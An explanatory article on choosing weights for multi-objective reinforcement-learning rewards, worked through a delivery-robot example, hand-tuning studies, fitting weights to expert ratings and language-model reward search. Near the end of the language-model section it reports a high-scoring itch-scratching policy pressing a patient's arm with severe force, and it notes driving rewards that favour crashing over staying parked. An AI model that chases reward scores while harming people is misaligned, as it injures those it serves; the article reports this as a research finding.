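# Setting the weights of a multi-objective reward from expert ratings

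## Objectives, weights and expert ratings

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought higher rewards. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. Writing this rule is hard even for a single aim, and harder when the system has several aims at once, because the rule must also specify how much each one counts.

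Objectives often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes a hydroelectric reservoir whose operators want plenty of power, enough water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding. Holding back water for the irrigation season raises the lake, which makes flooding more likely. In language-model training, engineers reward a model for both correct answers and short ones, two objectives that *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) treats as implicitly competing. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward for each objective by a weight and add the results. An engineer can adjust the weights by hand, an expert can state them, or they can be derived from an expert's ratings of the system's behaviour.

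### Runs, objectives and features

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action the system can take in each situation. A run is one recorded execution of the task, which papers call a trajectory or a rollout. For a language model, a run is one response. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward function as one that assigns a number to each step, based on the situation before the action, the action and the situation after it. The return of a run is the sum of these numbers, with a discount that makes later steps count for less. The example below leaves out the discount, so "the reward of a run" means the plain sum.

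Chance affects every run, so the same policy can earn different rewards. For example, a robot may find a door open on one run and closed on the next. Training therefore aims to find "the best policy", meaning the one with the highest average reward over runs.

An objective is one thing the system should achieve or avoid, such as speed or smoothness. A computer cannot add up smoothness itself, so each objective needs a feature, a measured quantity of the run that stands for it. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues trained a robot hand to grasp objects from human ratings. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, they mention features such as the smallest distance to a goal position and the energy used over the run. They make the convenient but strong assumption that the reward depends on the run only through its features. If a robot parks across a wheelchair ramp and no feature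 records where it parks, no choice of weights will penalise it for parking there.

### The delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels across a campus. Two features describe each run, the minutes it took and the number of hard jolts on the way. An expert looks at the run and rates it from 0 to 10, and suppose that the ratings follow this formula exactly:

Reward = 13 − 0.5 × minutes − 2 × jolts

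The fastest possible trip takes six minutes, so a perfect run earns 10.

| Run | Minutes | Hard jolts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and smooth | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Brisk, over one kerb | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Slow and smooth | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Rushed | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers 0.5 and 2 are the weights. A weight is the number of points that one unit of a feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. Each minute subtracts half a point and each jolt subtracts two, so one jolt lowers the reward as much as four minutes, which is why the brisk run and the slow one receive the same reward.

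Hayes and colleagues point out that if every objective could be bought and sold on an open market, the weights would be the prices per unit. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses a case in which a weight is the price of pollution, which is not yet known when training begins. It can then make sense to compute a set of policies, so that one of them is optimal whatever the price turns out to be. Jolts have no market price, so their weight has to be found another way.

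A weighted sum is attractive because it turns several objectives into one ordinary reward, which any standard training algorithm can use. The robot can lose half a point each minute and two points at each jolt, as they happen, and its total will equal the weighted sum computed at the end. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that, in theory, a weighted sum offers nothing that a single reward function does not. It helps in practice because the separate objectives are easier to specify than the whole reward. A weighted sum of minutes and jolts cannot express some preferences, such as an absolute ban on a third jolt.

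A weight fixes an exchange rate inside the reward, but it does not fix the behaviour that results. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer cannot count on doubling the power from the reservoir by doubling the weight on power, since the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. Suppose the robot has only two routes, the ten-minute one with a kerb and the smooth one of fourteen minutes. Raising the weight on jolts from 0.2 to 1.9 changes nothing, because the short route still has the higher reward, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 switches the robot to the long route. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

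### A weight needs its unit

The robot's weight on time is 0.5 per minute, or about 0.0083 per second. If the robot's software starts to log time in seconds and the engineer forgets to change the 0.5, a jolt will be penalized only as much as four seconds of travel, and the best policy will bump over a kerb whenever that saves five seconds.

Converting weights to percentages hides their dependence on units. Hayes and colleagues follow the common convention that weights are positive and sum to 1 (costs such as minutes then enter as negative amounts). Dividing the robot's weights by their total of 2.5 gives 0.2 for time and 0.8 for jolts, which seems to show that smoothness matters four times as much as speed. With time in seconds, the same calculation gives roughly 0.004 and 0.996, but the trade-off and the best policy are the same. Neither pair of numbers measures how much the expert cares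 about smoothness as such, and an expert who has to name shares like these would also need to know how widely each feature varies.

Real tasks combine objectives measured in different units. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the example of a vacuuming robot whose reward might combine square feet cleaned, power consumption in kilowatt-hours and motor effort in newtons or newton-metres. A practitioner may be sure that cleaning comes first but still not know what weights to choose without knowing how large each of these numbers usually gets. Their algorithm replaces weights with limits, set by the practitioner, on how far each objective may move the policy at each update. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, call the difficulty of choosing weights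 the "objective calibration problem" and list it among the open problems of the field.

Language-model rewards can differ in scale even though they have no physical units. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call external software tools, using a format reward of either 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. At equal weights, correctness can change the total reward by six points, and formatting by only one. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one reward lies between 0 and 1 and the size of the other depends on the model's vocabulary. When the two were added without adjustment, the second had roughly ten times as much influence as the first on the updates to the model.

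Both papers address this by normalizing each reward separately before applying the weights. Within the group of responses to one prompt, they subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. This stops one reward from dominating the other through scale alone, but the weights still depend on units, because each weight now applies to one standard deviation, which can change from group to group. For example, suppose the delivery robot's two rewards have equal weights. In a group where the standard deviation is three minutes for delivery time and one for jolts, one jolt counts as much as three minutes. If the standard deviation for time is six minutes instead, one jolt counts as much as six minutes, even though nobody's view of jolts has changed.

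### Multiplying all the weights

Multiplying everything in the robot's formula by ten means that each minute subtracts 5 points and each jolt subtracts 20. A jolt still counts as much as four minutes. Every policy's average reward becomes ten times what it was, so the policies stay in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general result that multiplying a reward by any positive number preserves the set of optimal policies. A negative number would reverse the order, and zero would make all policies equal. Only the ratios between weights therefore affect which policy is best. The robot's two weights leave one ratio to set, the number of minutes a jolt is worth, and a system with five objectives has four ratios to set.

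The 13 doesn't change which policy is best either. Every run receives it once, so it raises all policies by the same amount. It aligns the formula with the expert's scale from 0 to 10. It has to be added once per run, because adding 13 points every minute would reward the robot for taking longer.

These results concern which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, is sensitive to the size of its rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that rescaling the reward more than doubled PPO's average result on three simulated movement tasks, and that multiplying by a constant was enough. Its hypothesized explanation is that rewards should match the scale of the algorithm's initial estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes PPO failing on even the smallest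 problem in its tests with unscaled rewards, and uses scaling to address this. Some algorithms also give the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Larger rewards reduce the bonus's relative influence, and Skalse and colleagues find that the resulting policies depend on scale. An engineer may therefore have good reason to adjust the overall size of the weights as a training setting, while keeping the ratios that express the trade-off unchanged.

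### Three sources of weights

An engineer tuning by hand picks weights, trains the system, watches its behaviour and changes the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe reward design in general as this sort of trial and error, guided by knowledge of the task. The tuning effort is the human time and the training runs that this process takes.

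A stated weight is one that an expert names directly, as in "a jolt is as bad as four minutes." For example, Hayes and colleagues report that wind farm controllers often use a weighted sum of power output and strain on the turbines, with weights based on the operators' expertise.

An inferred weight is estimated from an expert's judgements of behaviour. The expert rates runs or chooses between them, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements. For instance, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* proposes fitting its weights to a set of human preferences with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. The rating effort is the time people spend judging runs.

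Inferring the weights depends on what the expert rates. An overall rating is one number for the whole run. If she gives a 6 both to a fast run with one jolt and to a slow, smooth run, her ratings contain an exchange rate between speed and smoothness, even if she couldn't put it into words.

A component score rates the run on one objective only. The same expert might give the brisk run 8 for speed and 7 for smoothness, and the slow run 6 and 10. These scores don't determine which run is better, since a laboratory that ships blood samples and a sandwich shop could agree on all four and still want different robots. The trade-off has to come from stated weights or from overall ratings of the same runs. Component scores do show where a run lost points, which a single overall rating does not. They also differ from features, since a person scoring smoothness may notice a parcel sliding about that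 the jolt counter missed. Drago and colleagues cite work that collects feedback on each objective separately, and other work that assumes the expert combines the objectives internally, using weights nobody else knows.

People cannot rate every run that training requires, so developers use a reward model to predict the reward of unrated runs. A reward model is a function fitted to human judgements, and the simplest kind is a weighted sum with inferred weights. Daniel and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Their robot could therefore request a rating only when the prediction was uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for training language models. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences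 and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model on responses that the reward model has scored.

### Who counts as an expert

The expert must be able to judge the task, but need not be able to perform it or write a reward function. Daniel and colleagues describe using the human "as an expert in evaluating task executions". Their example is throwing a basketball, which is hard to demonstrate on a robot because the demonstrator must be good both at throwing and at throwing with the robot's arm. For parcels, the clerk who unpacks them may have enough expertise.

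Daniel and colleagues cite earlier work on robot grasping in which grasps that people taught by guiding the robot's hand outperformed grasps chosen by specialists' measures of stability. They conclude that even experts often design reward functions that work badly, while non-experts can recognize a good grasp. Their own experiments support only part of this conclusion, because the human raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the algorithm and its features. They left testing how well non-experts would do to future work.

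## Setting the weights by hand

To tune the weights by hand, an engineer proposes values, trains with them, watches the result, adjusts the weights and repeats. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this trial-and-error reward design. Because the reward keeps changing, the engineer has to judge the results by something else, either her own impression or a separate measure such as the share of parcels that arrive undamaged.

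Suppose the delivery robot's engineer wants it to take the smooth route and starts with a jolt weight of 0.2. She raises the weight to 0.5, 1 and then 1.9, retraining the robot from scratch each time, but it keeps bumping over the kerb. After four rounds, she still doesn't know how close she is to the weight at which it would switch routes. If she then jumps to 20, the robot takes the smooth route here, but it will also make a half-hour detour to avoid a single kerb elsewhere on the campus.

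Rounds can also be slow. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated human bodies driven by muscles, and a single change to the reward can require 12 to 72 hours of training on a modern workstation. At that rate, four rounds take two to twelve days.

Most practitioners nevertheless work this way. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and corresponded with the researchers who wrote ten of them. Eight author groups explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from a wider range of fields and found that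 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

### Errors that survive tuning

The engineer sees only the behaviour that training produces, so a bad trade-off can stay in the weights unnoticed. Knox and colleagues looked for such errors by calculating the total reward for two imaginary drives under nine of the published driving rewards. The car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination in the first drive, and never leaves its parking space in the second. The drive that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine rewards.

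They also worked out how often a car could crash before driving earned less, on average, than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. Five completed trips then make up for one crash, and any car that does better than that should drive. By this calculation none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, as far as the researchers could estimate it. The most cautious one would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which nobody should hold to road-safety standards.)

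One argument for a small crash penalty is that the car crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the engineer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. She then uses the smaller weight only temporarily, and has also written down the weight she intends.

Published rewards rarely separate these two purposes. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, alongside outcomes such as avoiding collisions. Adding such hints is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separate shaping reward, or when watching the system changes the engineer's mind about what she wants. They object to it in other cases because the reward is supposed to define the problem, and the engineer is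 adjusting the problem to suit one attempted solution.

### Weights fitted to one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward function's success depends on the training algorithm. Their test bed, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At every step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These four numbers are the weights, and the features are the number of steps the agent spends in each combination.

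The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' success. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor for later rewards from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Changing the learning rate, the size of each update, gave 0.11. In both cases, a function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under the other.

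Swapping the whole algorithm had a similar effect. With a smaller set of 107 reward functions, the taus for six pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, where the score is total success over 5,000 training episodes. The scores therefore partly measure how quickly an agent learns, and a reward that led to good behaviour only late in training would rank low. That is still a problem for an engineer tuning by hand, who usually stops each round early and may then train the final system for longer or with a newer algorithm.

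In the second part of the study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four reward functions each. Most (83%) submitted one that was valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but 53% submitted one that would have led even a perfectly trained agent to do the wrong thing in at least some layouts.

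The usual cause was that participants misunderstood how the numbers affect the agent. Most set them by judging how good each condition was on its own. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy was then to stand at the water drinking indefinitely, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step it spends there, even though each value may look reasonable by itself. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

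Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted, in the loose sense that they had tried a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. All of these results come from a single toy task, but it had only four weights and its measure of success was known exactly. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a training setting.

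### A task that tolerates loose weights

Some tasks are more forgiving. Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies for simulated arms that point at targets, follow moving ones or press the right button when a signal appears. At each step the reward was

Reward = (bonus weight × task completed) − (distance weight × distance to target) − (effort weight × effort)

where "task completed" is 1 when the arm reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The distance term was essential, because without it the arm had nothing to guide it towards the target, and the bonus made sure that it finished the task. Effort was optional. The arm could succeed with an effort weight of zero, although a suitable weight made its movements more regular. Their advice is to leave effort out unless the arm trembles, which spares the engineer one of the three weights.

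The delivery robot example explains this tolerance. The robot behaved the same at every jolt weight from 0.2 to 1.9, and when one policy is best across a wide range of weights, a rough guess is enough. But Selder and colleagues studied basic arm movements, in which reaching the target quickly and with little effort may not conflict much, and they do not extend their advice to tasks with ambiguous goals.

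### Checking weights before training

An engineer can also test weights on runs she already has. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert first compares pairs of runs, or ranks a set of them. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the expert's order and the order that the reward function gives to the same runs:

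Coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the expert. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The four runs of the delivery robot show how setting the weights by hand works. The engineer keeps the time weight at 0.5 and tries two weights for jolts.

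| Run | Expert's rating | Reward, jolt weight 0.2 | Reward, jolt weight 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and smooth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Brisk, over one kerb | 6 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Slow and smooth | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rushed | 3 | 8.4 | 3.3 |

Four runs make six pairs. With a jolt weight of 0.2, the reward agrees with the expert on the three pairs that include the fast, smooth run. It disagrees on two, because it ranks the rushed run above both the brisk and the slow one. The expert rated the brisk and slow runs equally, but the reward does not. The coefficient is therefore (3 − 2) / √(5 × 6), or 0.18. With a jolt weight of 1.9, the reward agrees with the expert on every pair except that tie, and the coefficient is 0.91. At exactly 2, it reaches 1. The engineer who saw no change in the robot's route between weights of 0.2 and 1.9 would have seen the coefficient rise, without training anything.

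The coefficient counts disagreements but ignores how serious they are. The car's reward is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing averages 4 points, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. That is the only disagreement among the six pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is still fairly high, at 0.67. The coefficient also depends on which runs the expert sees. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ visibly in behaviour, and in Hungry Thirsty they found that coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

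In their user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions, with and without the coefficient. The study used a ranking of 12 runs computed from the task's own measure of success in place of an expert's ranking. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. They also rated their mental workload lower on a seven-point scale, at 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart added, compared with 3.19 without either. They took less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timing left out the work of ranking the runs.

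Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight weights from scratch. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Six participants also saw the coefficient each time they changed the weights. The other five saw only the total reward of each run, from which they could have counted how often the reward agreed with the expert.

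The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The groups had only six and five participants, so one person could change these averages considerably. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, were 18 and 20 percentage points. If they describe the spread between participants, an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points among five people means that one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. The difference between the groups was narrowly significant (p = 0.042), and a larger study could easily find a smaller difference.

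Participants who saw the coefficient changed their weights only slightly less often than the others, 44 times on average compared with 50, but they reported about 30% less workload. Nobody trained an agent during the session, because waiting for training would have made the study impractical, so the study covers the choice of weights but not the rest of the loop. Because participants made so many adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues tried learning the weights by maximizing the coefficient directly.

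### Setting weights one environment at a time

A change to the weights that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) was an early attempt to spare designers this repeated adjustment. The designer sets separate weights for each environment, and a statistical procedure infers one common reward from them.

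Suppose the delivery robot can reach the library in ten minutes over a kerb or in twelve by a smooth route, and the expert prefers the smooth route. The designer keeps the time penalty at 0.5 points per minute and sets the jolt penalty to 8 points, which makes the robot take the smooth route. At the gym, the smooth route takes twenty minutes and the route over a kerb takes ten. The expert prefers the faster route, so the designer sets the jolt penalty to 0.5 points. Each jolt penalty gives the wrong route at the other building. Together, the expert's two preferences show that the penalty should be between 1 and 5 points. Below 1, the robot would go over the kerb to save two minutes at the library, and above 5, it would take ten extra minutes to avoid the kerb at the gym.

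Ratner and colleagues do this with probabilities. They treat the designer's weights as evidence about the true reward, an idea they take from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment at hand:

P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting run)

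The number β measures how reliable the designer is. Multiplying the probabilities for all environments together, and by any prior belief about the weights, gives the plausibility of each candidate for the true weights. The robot plans with the average. If the designer never errs and every jolt weight from 0 to 10 was equally plausible beforehand, the average in the example is 3, which gives the right route to both buildings.

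The researchers tested the method on people recruited online. Thirty people used sliders to set weights for five grid maps, and sixty did so for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. All of them also tried the usual method of setting one set of weights for all environments. Setting weights separately for each environment took 51.4% less time on average. It also cut regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments.

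In further tests with grid maps, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it disappeared when a map contained only two or all five. The method also saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The task was easier than most real reward design. Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so they never had to decide what they wanted, and planning software could show the effect of new weights without any training.

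The choice of environments also matters. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let an algorithm pick the next environment to show the designer. This recovered good rewards faster than picking environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. The experiments used simulated designers, so it is unknown whether people would gain as much.

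### Language models in the loop

Language models can now propose and revise the weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the common procedure. A language model receives a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy with each one, scores the policies and keeps the best reward. The model then gets a summary of the results and writes the next batch. In one round of Eureka, a well-known method, a model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The robot succeeded in 89% of attempts with the best reward and in none with the worst.

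The methods differ mainly in how they score and select rewards. Eureka uses the benchmark's measure of success. RDA replaces that measure with a model that rates, from images of a run, how much of the task the robot completed. CARD saves training time by first checking that a new reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures, much as the alignment coefficient does. REvolve keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the best one.

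The comparison covered six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Nearly all the methods trained 40 policies per search, so they save the engineer's time but not training runs. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and RDA on the fourth, while no other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback. A combination of simple choices, found after trying just 24 configurations, outperformed all six published methods. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, so the ranking might change with a different language model.

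Later rounds of revision improved the rewards less and less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and the model soon turns to adjusting their coefficients, as human engineers do. In a test on ten tasks, Eureka was allowed 16 rewards per task. On seven of the tasks, it did about equally well whether it wrote all 16 at once or used feedback to revise them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were harder.

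The search also did not move towards the reward that the benchmark's designers had written. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the two rewards grew significantly in ten cases over five rounds and shrank in one. The search found rewards that trained better policies, which was also the aim of Booth's participants, but an engineer should not take the weights in those rewards as a measure of what matters in the task.

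A high score did not guarantee acceptable behaviour either. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated recordings and judged every high-scoring walking or crawling policy unnatural. The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between score and acceptable behaviour unless the score also covers how the robot does the task.

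## Working out weights from overall ratings

When the reward is a weighted sum, finding the weights that best reproduce an expert's overall ratings is a standard statistics problem, and an engineer can solve it by hand if there are only two features.

### Least squares on four runs

Suppose the delivery robot's expert rates these four runs from 0 to 10:

| Run | Minutes | Hard jolts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
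| A | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The engineer assumes that the ratings follow a weighted sum with unknown numbers a, b and c:

Rating = c − a × minutes − b × jolts

For any choice of the three numbers, each run has an error, the difference between the expert's rating and the formula's. Least squares chooses the numbers that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

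Minimise Σ (rating − (c − a × minutes − b × jolts))²

Software solves this for any number of runs and features with the formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Each row of X holds a 1, the minutes and the jolts of one run, and y is the list of ratings. (The penalties come out as negative numbers.)

These four runs allow a shortcut, because each travel time occurs once with jolts and once without. The engineer can therefore work out each weight separately, using how far each run lies from the average of 8 minutes and 1 jolt:

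a = −Σ (minutes − 8) × rating / Σ (minutes − 8)² = −(−20 + 16 − 12 + 8) / 16 = 0.5

b = −Σ (jolts − 1) × rating / Σ (jolts − 1)² = −(−10 − 8 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 2

The average rating is 7, so c is 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 1, or 13. The fit has recovered the formula behind the ratings, and one jolt again lowers the rating as much as four extra minutes.

### Runs that cannot separate the weights

Now suppose the engineer has only runs A and D. Run D took four more minutes and had two more jolts, and the expert gave it six fewer points, so

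4a + 2b = 6

One equation cannot fix two weights. All of the following pairs reproduce both ratings exactly, with c set to 10 + 6a:

| Points per minute (a) | Points per jolt (b) | What one jolt is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | more than any delay |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 0 | nothing |

The robot would choose different routes under these pairs of weights. If one route takes ten minutes with one jolt at a kerb and the other is smooth but takes fourteen, the smooth route scores three points higher under the first pair and three points lower under the third.

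Rating A and D again does not help, and neither do further runs in which every two extra minutes come with one extra jolt. A run of eight minutes and one jolt, rated 7, gives 2a + b = 3, which is the same equation divided by two. Runs on a real campus can easily follow this pattern if the long paths are also the rough ones. The fit is perfect, so the engineer cannot detect the problem from it. Some software picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit, here 1.2 and 0.6, which would make a jolt worth half a minute. Only a run that breaks the pattern can determine both weights. Adding run B gives 4a = 2, so a = 0.5 and b = 2.

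### From rating noise to weight error

Real experts don't give the same run the same rating every time. If the expert had given run A a 9 instead of a 10, least squares would have returned 0.375 per minute and 1.75 per jolt, making a jolt worth about 4.7 minutes.

Suppose each rating contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, whatever its cause. When the features are uncorrelated, as in the four runs, the standard error of a weight is

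Standard error = noise / √Σ (feature − its average)²

The error in the time weight is 1/√16, or 0.25 points per minute, which is half the weight itself. The error in the jolt weight is 1/√4, or 0.5 points per jolt. Both errors affect the exchange rate, and by the usual approximation a jolt is worth four minutes, give or take 2.2.

The standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings. If the expert rates each run four times, sixteen ratings in all, they halve to 0.125 and 0.25. Estimating the exchange rate to within half a minute takes about 80 ratings. This assumes the errors are independent, so an expert who remembers her first rating and repeats it adds no information.

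Correlated features make the errors larger. If r is the correlation between two features, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated features of the same spread. At a correlation of 0.9, this factor is about 5.3. The standard error of the time weight rises from 0.25 to 0.57, which is more than the weight itself, and the engineer needs about 5.3 times as many ratings to bring it back to 0.25. With runs A and D alone, the correlation is exactly 1 and the factor is infinite.

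When the features are positively correlated, the errors in the two penalties also tend to offset each other. If the time weight comes out too high, the jolt weight usually comes out too low. The formula can then predict ratings well on runs like the ones it was fitted to, even though its exchange rate between time and jolt is badly wrong.

### Weights from telephone callers

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems have fitted weights this way since the 1990s. *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating such systems, uses linear regression to estimate how much task success and various costs contribute to user satisfaction. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) describes ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone and used the fitted formula as its reward.

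The researchers collected 219 dialogues from 73 users. After each call, the user filled in a survey about matters such as the pace of the conversation and whether ELVIS had understood. The sum of the answers served as the satisfaction score. (So the survey's designers had already decided how much each answer counted.) The fitted formula was

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

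Completion records whether the user thought the task was done, and recognition measures how well ELVIS recognized what the user said. Interruptions is the share of utterances on which the user cut in, and rejections is the share that ELVIS could not recognize with enough confidence. The researchers first put the features on a common scale, so the weights do not apply to raw units.

The positive weight on rejections is odd, because few callers like hearing that the system didn't understand them. But the recognition score already takes rejections into account, so the two features overlap. The weight of 0.15 describes the effect of more rejections among dialogues with the same recognition score, where it may well be better for the system to ask again than to act on a misheard request. An engineer who read the weight as a general preference for rejections would build a system that irritates callers.

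ELVIS then learned from this reward when to take the lead in the conversation and how to read and summarise messages. Six new users made 18 calls to the trained system. They were more satisfied than the users in the training calls, when ELVIS chose strategies at random, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and for 38% in calls held back from the fitting. Other fits have been much worse. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) explained only 13.6% of the variation in users' ratings of a chatbot, but 86.5% of the variation in conversation length. They suggest that length may be the more reliable measure for automatic training. But it could still be the wrong objective, because people also talk for longer when a system keeps misunderstanding them.

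The weights can be accurate even when the formula fits the ratings poorly. Suppose the noise in the robot's ratings has a standard deviation of 3 points and the expert rates each of the four runs 100 times. The correct formula then explains only about 36% of the variation, but the standard errors of the weights are 0.075 per minute and 0.15 per jolt, which is precise enough for most purposes. Similarly, Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation*, found that their formula fitted the original data badly but still made accurate predictions for real users. A poor fit is more worrying when the cause is a missing feature, because more ratings of the same kind cannot fix that.

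Weights fitted to one group's ratings may also fail to predict another's. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a linear model fitted to novices' dialogues could not predict the scores of experienced users. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) argues that methods of this type assume reliable ratings, which are hard to obtain.

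### Ratings in categories

Some experts would rather call a run bad, acceptable or good than give it a number. An engineer could code the three categories as 0, 1 and 2 and use least squares, but this assumes that the step from bad to acceptable is as large as the step from acceptable to good. White, Wu and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between categories in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

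The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. The method adds up the predictions over each rated run and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places the boundaries between rating categories so that each category contains as many runs as the expert put there. If she called one run bad, two acceptable and one good, one boundary lies midway between the two lowest totals and the other midway between the two highest.

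Next, the method calculates the probability that the expert would put a run with rescaled total R into category i, which lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁:

Q(i) = exp(−k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k × (R − Bⱼ) × (R − Bⱼ₊₁))

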